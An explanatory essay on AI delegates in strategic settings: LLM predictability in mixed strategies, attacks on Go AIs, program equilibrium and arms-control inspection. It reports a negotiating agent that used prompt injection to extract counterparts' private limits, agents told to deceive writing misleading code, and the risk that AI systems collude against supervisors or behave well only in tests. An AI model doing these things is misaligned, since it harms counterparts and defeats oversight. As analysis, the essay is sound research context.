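The $80 prize makes Top attractive, but if Column expects Top, it picks Right and Row gets only $10. In equilibrium Row picks Top half the time, because that is the only mix at which Column earns the same average, $15, from Left and Right. Raising Row's prize changes how often Column picks Left, but not how often Row picks Top. With the prize at $80, Column picks Left one time in eight, which gives Row an average of $18.75 from either action.

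When the models reasoned before answering, they picked Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the highest multiplier. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human players did the same. Against a delegate that picks Top 97% of the time, a rival that always picks Right earns an average of 0.97 × $20 + 0.03 × $10 = $19.70, which is 31% more than the $15 it would earn in equilibrium. The delegate's average falls from $18.75 to $10.30, so it loses nearly twice as much as the rival gains.

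Foster's prompt described a one-time decision against an unknown participant, and Top is a reasonable choice in that setting. It has a higher expected payoff than Bottom whenever Column picks Left more than one time in eight, and four of the six models picked Left more often than that when they played as Column. Top becomes a mistake once the rival has seen how the delegate, or another delegate built on the same model, usually plays.

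With the lowest multiplier, the game is symmetrical, and the models picked Top about half the time. Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, and Gemma, as Row, picked the action listed first in all 1,440 of these games. A rival who could see the prompt would have predicted every choice.

Foster also read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma compared equilibrium play to flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

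### The right odds, badly followed

A model might fail at this game because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow the right ones. To separate these problems, Foster used a task with no opponent. The prompt asked the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and another letter otherwise. When the odds were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the letter that was supposed to be more likely, and Luna did so in all but six of 960 replies.

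Older models did much the same. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight of them to answer "1" or "0" with given probabilities. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, made essentially no difference in the one model tested this way.

Yang and Zhang also tested models on a practical problem from genetics. A fragment of genetic code matched two genes equally well, and the model had to assign it to one of them. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. All five models in this test worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost always chose B. Yang and Zhang suspect that training causes this, because developers reward models for answering questions that have one correct answer.

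Models behaved differently when they were given a record of their earlier choices. In Foster's task, each model made ten choices in a row at even odds. Five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, much like the hider in matching pennies who alternates between left and right. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, an even split that ten tosses of a fair coin produce only about a quarter of the time.

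### What a random-number tool repairs

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model that should choose J one-third of the time can call the tool and choose J if the number is below one-third. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool in nearly every decision. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce.

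The tool helped less in the game, where the prompt didn't state which probabilities to use or require the model to use the tool. To measure exploitability, Foster used half of a model's replies to each version of the prompt to find the opponent's best action, then calculated what that action earned against the other half. For the commercial models, each half had only five replies. The table shows the opponent's average gain over its equilibrium payoff across all the games. The tool-use column covers only games with the two higher multipliers.

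| Model | Games in which it used the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma used the tool in 98% of the symmetrical games but hardly ever when Row's prize was larger, and with the highest multiplier it still picked Top 99% of the time. Gemini also used the tool less as the prize rose. Nemotron kept using the tool, but with the wrong odds. As Column with the highest multiplier, it picked Left 31% of the time, when equilibrium requires 12.5%. An opponent can profit from wrong proportions even if random numbers make each choice unpredictable.

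For Haiku and Luna, the opponent's gain with the tool was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the samples were small, and an opponent who knew their exact probabilities might still gain as much as 14% against Haiku or 18% against Luna.

Foster advises owners to give the delegate the probabilities and a randomizing tool whenever the right mix is known. That works for a game with four outcomes, but in a long negotiation or a day's trading the owner may not know the right mix either. Yang and Zhu found no way to solve a full dynamic version of their trading model.

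### Random choices without a tool

A better prompt can also fix how a model carries out a random choice. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters first and then use it to make the choice. For example, a model can add up the characters' numerical codes and choose one action if the sum is odd and the other if it is even.

This works even if the string isn't very random. Suppose each of ten characters independently has an 80% chance of having an odd code. The sum is then even with probability

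½ × (1 + 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 50.3%

so the biases nearly cancel out. When Misaki and Akiba asked five models to choose between two options with unequal odds, the method reduced a standard measure of error by 85% to 98%. It also helped a model play rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns.

Training can help too. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 fairly small models on requests for random numbers. Errors typically fell to between a quarter and a half of their previous size on types of distribution left out of the training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic.

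These methods mostly help a model follow a mixed strategy. Recognizing when to use one is a separate skill, which *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested in a game whose equilibrium requires as much randomness as possible. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt, while stronger ones randomized more, especially when told that uniformly random play was the equilibrium.

### How quickly models adapt to an opponent

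Against weaker opponents, even the strong models in that experiment stopped randomizing and exploited the opponents' fixed patterns. This makes sense if the pattern is real, since a player who always randomizes earns nothing extra from an opponent's mistakes. But a rival could fake a weakness to make the delegate predictable, much as the bait transactions on Ethereum drew in the sandwich bots.

There is some evidence that models can detect a change in an opponent's behavior within a few rounds. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the opponent switched strategy partway through, the AI players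 took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, and people took 5.4.

That comparison is weak evidence that models adapt faster than people, because only ten people took part and, according to the paper's introduction, the models adapted more slowly than humans. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes models' difficulties to broken links between what they observe, what they believe about the opponent and how they act. A model may therefore describe a rival's habits correctly but fail to exploit them, as Foster's models calculated an equilibrium but didn't play it.

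But a rival doesn't need a language model to read a delegate. It could train a specialized program, like the market maker in Jafree and colleagues' simulation, or simply count past choices, which was enough in Foster's game.

### One model, many delegates

A rival can learn about a delegate without encountering it if other delegates use the same model. Foster measured how often two separate runs of a model chose the same action when given the same prompt. When the runs played as Row with the highest multiplier and no tool, they agreed 90% to 99% of the time, compared with the 50% expected in equilibrium.

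The rival may not need the exact prompt. Changing the letters and order of the options strongly affected a model's choices when the payoffs left it indifferent, but rarely made a detectable difference to the commercial models' choices with the two higher multipliers. But these were small changes, and a delegate with different instructions or a different history might behave differently. Foster expects findings about one delegate to apply to others only when their prompts and settings are comparable.

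Copies of a model also struggle to give different answers from each other when that is their aim. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the instructions rewarded two copies of the same model for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time on average, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. The models' written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer would be best, but copies of a model tend to treat the same answers as obscure. They matched less often when they first wrote a long list of answers and then chose from it at random.

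Pairs of different models matched less often, so using a less common model gives some protection. This would have helped little in Foster's game, where all six models picked Top at least 95% of the time at the highest multiplier.

Shared models also make probing much easier than it was in the Chicago futures market or along the Soviet border. A rival who can rent or download the model behind a delegate can test it thousands of times without the delegate's owner noticing.

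Finding a model's weaknesses is more profitable when more companies use the model. Suppose a rival spends $1 million to find a weakness worth $500 in each negotiation. If one company uses the model for 100 negotiations a year, the weakness is worth $50,000 a year, but if 200 companies each use it that often, it is worth $10 million a year.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of using the same algorithm for all decisions of one kind. They discuss fields such as hiring and lending, where one worry is that a single system could reject the same person everywhere. Their argument is less reassuring about delegates, because rivals have a reason to search for a shared model's mistakes and trigger them on purpose.

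Rival governments might avoid part of the problem by using models that the other side can't rent. But if a government used one model for all its delegates, a rival could still learn from a trade negotiation how a delegate might behave in a border dispute.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

Attack and defense have a longer history in Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go AI that plays far better than any human. The attacking program practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo until it found positions in which KataGo made disastrous mistakes. It won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well.

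In the main attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable such rings are. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help. The attack also beat other Go programs that it was not trained against, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, lists five, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

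*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the improved version never lost to the original attacker. But after more training, which took 8% as much computing as the defense, the attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the same trick.

Tseng and colleagues next put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an attacker that had adapted to the previous version. The final version could handle nearly all the earlier attacks, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against it, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. This attacker did worse when KataGo searched more deeply before moving, but another attacker won 42% of its games against a very deep search.

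Finally, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness, but the new program had it too. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes.

The defenses worked against known attacks and reduced the success of some new ones, but they didn't remove the underlying weakness. Random moves wouldn't have removed it either, because KataGo misjudged the position. An AI delegate could likewise follow a perfect mix in familiar situations and still have a blind spot elsewhere. But the attackers could practice as much as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and a delegate's owner could deny rivals that advantage.

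### Negotiators that revealed their limits

Private information can also leak through conversation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition for AI negotiators that researchers at MIT held in February 2025. In an early version of the study, 253 entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent and could practice with simple cases before submitting it. Every agent then bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

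The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means planting text that another AI system mistakes for an instruction. Its counterparts revealed their private bargaining positions, and it then pressed for terms close to their limits. As with ITG's customers, randomizing can't protect a secret, such as the highest price a buyer can pay, once it has leaked.

The trick hurt the agent in the competition, because the rankings also counted how counterparts rated the negotiation, and the agent's ratings were in the bottom 4%. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation, working through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. Its instructions also included safeguards to stop counterparts from extracting this preparation. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and its ratings from counterparts were among the highest, so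 guarding its secrets didn't make it unpleasant to deal with.

Warm agents, whose instructions emphasized friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often than cold ones but earned less from each deal. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents still earned more overall. Agents with more dominant instructions earned more from each deal. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one agent instructed to use "ruthless tactics" did poorly because its counterparts often walked away.

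These are correlations, since Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, and entrants who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways. In the early version, every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so some of the results may reflect how that model behaves. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to walk away.

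A steady manner can make a negotiator easier to read. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can hold an assigned personality more consistently than people can, even against a hostile counterpart, and that they carry nothing over from one negotiation to the next. An opponent can't wear such an agent down but can try the same trick again in a later negotiation, a weakness that Timber Hill's program shared.

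### Would competition make delegates harder to read?

Present language models given only the rules of the game are too predictable to use against a rival who has studied them. Foster's opponent gained between 16% and 56% after seeing at most 20 replies to each version of the prompt. The evidence comes mainly from simple games and from models weaker than today's best, which may do better. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It raised Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points in the task with stated probabilities.

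Competition would probably correct the simplest failures quickly. A random-number tool costs almost nothing, and trading firms already randomize the timing of their child orders. Owners may also have a lot to lose. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. At that rate, a company that buys $10 million of goods a year would lose $200,000, though the figure reflects differences in overall ability, not just predictability.

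Choosing the right mix and finding blind spots will take longer. To make it harder for rivals to find those blind spots first, an owner might keep the delegate's instructions private, give it special training, change it often or run it on a model that nobody else can use.

Competition therefore encourages secret rules as well as random choices. Secrecy may do little harm when a company is buying office chairs. But a government that hides its delegate's model and instructions to protect its bargaining tactics may also hide what would make it fight.

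## Whether an AI delegate could show its intentions and still hide its tactics

Like the hider in matching pennies, a government can keep its delegate's next move secret without hiding the rule that produces it. This works even when some targets matter more than others. Suppose a single guard protects two gates. An attacker gains 2 if the first gate is unguarded, 1 if the second is, and nothing if he meets the guard. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard always stands at the first gate, the attacker goes to the second and gains 1. If the guard spends half the time at each, the attacker goes to the first, gets through half the time, and again gains 1 on average.

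The defender does best to guard the first gate with probability 2/3. The attacker's average gain is then

first gate: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

second gate: 2/3 × 1 = 2/3

An attacker who knows these odds can do no better than this, so the defender could print them on a sign.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Researchers call problems like this security games. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that researchers usually assume the attacker sees the defender's probabilities and responds as well as possible.

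In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of software built on that assumption. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes how the program chose at random which roads into the airport would have checkpoints, and later which terminals the dog patrols would visit. It chose places more often if an attack there would do more harm. Officers could change the schedule, but the program warned them if their changes made it too predictable.

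Publishing the odds can even be better than hiding them. Pita and colleagues give an example with two players, a leader and a follower. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader picks A, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower therefore picks C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D. It therefore picks D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader could raise the chance of A to just under two-thirds and get an average of almost 3.67.

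But the follower has to believe the announcement, and once the follower has picked D, the leader would rather play A every time and collect 4. The guard at the gates has no such incentive. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a broad class of security games, the best odds to publish are also equilibrium odds when the attacker can't see them, so the defender can use the same odds either way. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), this requires only that a patrol able to protect a set of targets could also protect any subset of them.

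A delegate could use published odds in the same way, although today's language models would need a random-number tool to follow them. The oil fund did something similar when it announced its trading days but left the minute of most trades uncertain. But random choices don't conceal facts such as the highest price an owner would pay, and published odds don't prove that a delegate will keep an agreement when breaking it would be profitable.

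### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Both therefore defect and get 0.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. He proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, as summarized in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023).

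If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. The players cooperate out of self-interest, without a court or a second round in which to retaliate. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by submitting a cooperative program against one that always defects.

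A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, the two programs defect against each other even though both programmers wanted to cooperate. Rival governments that built their delegates separately would almost never produce identical code.

### Cooperation between different programs

One solution is for each program to run the other and copy what it does, but the programs could then run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld avoided this in 2019 with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program does against it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs of this kind.

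If the small probability is 5%, two such programs run each other an average of 20 times before one run ends in unconditional cooperation. Every earlier run then copies that result, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, which earns it an average of 0.15 instead of 2.

With three players, each run that doesn't stop starts two more. Since each run has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the number of runs tends to grow without limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by giving all the programs the same random signal, which makes them stop together.

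Another solution is a program called DupocBot, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that are certain to cooperate in return.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided that they can search for long enough proofs. This is less obvious, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate meets the theorem's condition. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*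 (2022) reports several surprising results of this kind, in which programs cooperate when one would expect them to defect, or the reverse.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, CupodBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they have to make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and loses, however long it searches for a proof.

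### How much a rival has to see

A delegate's owner may be unwilling to reveal all of its code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave eight small programs only partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it put enough probability on facing an opponent that it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium when the information reflected how the opponent behaves:

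| Probability a program requires before it cooperates | Transparency needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the second case, every equilibrium at 47% transparency resulted in mutual defection. At 48%, every population ended up cooperating in simulations where successful programs became more common.

These results suggest that an owner could keep much hidden and still show enough to support cooperation. But Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. A rival could read nine-tenths of a delegate's code and learn nothing useful if the hidden tenth decides whether to attack.

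Duclaux and colleagues also see a danger in cooperation between AI systems. Developers sometimes use one system to check another, and systems that can read each other may find it easier to collude against the people supervising them. A government that let a rival's delegate read its own would want to know that the two were not making deals at its expense.

### Language models that read and write code

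Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it wasn't relying much on labels such as "Tit for Tat".

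Newer models may well do better. But the models tested were less accurate on programs that make random choices, so a delegate that randomizes to protect itself may be harder for a rival to trust. Reading the code would still show more than watching the delegate's moves, which reveal a random rule only gradually.

In a second experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other. Before each round after the first, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

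Only the agents instructed to deceive often wrote "feints", code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the reader, and they didn't do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate longer competition, populations in the prisoner's dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a coin-collecting game, agents that only maximized their own score displaced both. A single model wrote the programs and another model decided which ones contained feints, so these results are tentative, but they show that making code public doesn't stop people or models from writing code that misleads.

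An AI delegate would also be much harder to read than these programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that the "program" could be a prompt that a person writes and a language model carries out. A rival could easily read an instruction never to attack first, but would have to trust the model to follow it.

### Telling secrets only to a rival bound by its promises

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program equilibrium to players with private information. They start with a state that could prove its strength but doesn't dare to. The following invented numbers illustrate this case.

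North and South dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. South thinks there is a 20% chance that North is strong and would win with probability 80%. An ordinary North would win with probability 50%. War is therefore worth 70 to a strong North and 40 to an ordinary one. South's best offer is 40, which an ordinary North accepts and a strong North rejects, so the risk of war is 20%.

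A strong North could let inspectors in, but they would also discover which of its two bases is poorly defended. If South raided that base, South would gain 5 and North would lose 15. Without an inspection, South won't guess which base to raid, because it would lose 10 if it chose the wrong one. After an inspection, South would offer 70 and then raid the poorly defended base, leaving North with 55. A strong North would rather fight, because it would get 70.

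Now suppose each state acts through a program the other can read. North's program reveals everything if South's program is bound to give a strong North 80 and not to raid its bases. Otherwise it reveals nothing. A strong North gets 80 instead of 70, and South gets 20 instead of the 10 it could expect from that war. An ordinary North still gets 40.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this method can support any achievable outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This includes outcomes that waste nothing on war. They also describe a program that does this without requiring its opponents to have identical code. The program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If it does so 1% of the time and the largest possible payoff is 100, a player could gain at most about 2 by cheating.

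The method works only if North can read South's promises without exposing its own secrets first. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate part of the program, or putting copies of both delegates in a secure "box". Inside the box, the copies would read each other's full code and report only what both programs had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their theory requires more transparency and a greater ability to commit than today's AI systems or human institutions have.

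### When inspection exposes weaknesses

Governments have long faced a similar problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that agreements usually fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much other information. The inspecting state might learn, for instance, how to attack a base or that the other side's army is weaker than it looked.

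In their model, a state promises not to build new weapons in return for better terms. It keeps the promise if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, their condition is

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a secret program succeeds before the next check, d is the chance that inspectors catch a program that hasn't yet succeeded, R is the reward for keeping the agreement, G is the value of the weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them. Suppose s is 20%, R is 20, G is 80 and k is 2. The right side is 14 and the left side is 4 + 16d, so inspectors need at least a 62.5% chance of catching a program that hasn't yet succeeded.

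If inspections only detected secret programs, the two states could always agree on a sufficient level of inspection. But suppose that once inspections can catch half of all secret programs, they also reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. Then the inspected state can't safely allow a detection rate above 50%, the inspecting state needs 62.5%, and there is no agreement that both would keep.

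Coe and Vaynman use the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam's fear of looking weak to his enemies may also have contributed.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that the problem is common, but they don't show that it caused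 every failure.

AI looks more like the weapons that states failed to limit than like warships. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to deploy and hard to distinguish from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has civilian uses too, and states don't want to give up the valuable ones. One computer could run a delegate that both negotiates trade deals and advises on missile strikes.

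Inspecting a delegate could also be unusually dangerous for its owner. A rival with a full copy could search it for blind spots, as researchers did with KataGo. The rival could then learn how to beat the delegate from an inspection meant to show that it won't attack first.

Owners may be able to reduce this risk through how they design their delegates. Coe and Vaynman find that inspection is safer when few other secrets are stored near the thing inspected. A government could put its delegate's firm limits, such as a ban on attacking first, in a small separate program that blocks any order violating them. The rival would inspect only that program, not the model that plans the bargaining. But a small program can enforce only simple limits. It could block an order to launch a missile more easily than it could detect an attack being prepared through a series of harmless-looking orders.

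### Is the inspected program the one in use?

A government could show its rival one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an obstacle to using their method in practice. It also weakens much of the theory of program equilibrium, which assumes that players run the code they reveal.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show that the file hasn't changed since the inspection. But it doesn't show that the computer making the decisions is using that file, or that no other computer can overrule that computer. Even if the model is the same, its owner may have given it new instructions. A government may also need to update its delegate often to fix weaknesses, and each update would require another inspection.

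A rival could test the delegate's behavior instead of its code. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests deter cheating only if the delegate can't distinguish them from real situations. Otherwise it could behave well in the tests and differently in a crisis. Reading the delegate's reasoning may not solve this either, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to their behavior.

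Nuclear inspectors have had an advantage here because they can measure physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty between the superpowers banned only the SS-20. The inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, which differed between the two missiles, so they could check for the banned type without taking a missile apart.

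Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

### Proposals for military AI

Some proposals would give rivals an equivalent of the neutron detector. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends "structured transparency", in which states verify limits on each other's weapons without seeing sensitive details. For example, they might agree on a technical test that a system has to pass and share only the result. Such checks would depend on provably secure software, which the essay predicts AI will make much easier to write. This is plausible, given how good AI has become at proving theorems, but secure software alone wouldn't reveal a second, undeclared system.

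States could start with confidence-building measures, which use openness and cooperation to reduce the risk of war without limiting weapons. Several governments have already disclosed how many nuclear missiles and bombers they have, and roughly how many warheads. For AI, states could exchange information about how they test military systems before using them. A rival would learn something about how carefully a state controls its delegates without receiving a copy of one.

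Progress has been slow. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, found that governments mostly take transparency to mean that their own soldiers understand a system. They are reluctant to show it to outsiders, since a rival might copy it or learn how to feed it false data, and they worry about revealing too much even about testing. Marijan gives the example of the AI systems that help Israel's military choose targets in Gaza. Israel denies that they select targets without human involvement but has said little about how they work, and its assurances have not satisfied critics.

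Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for treaties limiting military AI, because governments are still deciding how they want to use it. Private companies are also leading its development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear arms control has also weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

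Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that a change of leader or a period of domestic unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. If so, it would help to have inspection methods ready before then, but nobody has them yet for AI delegates.
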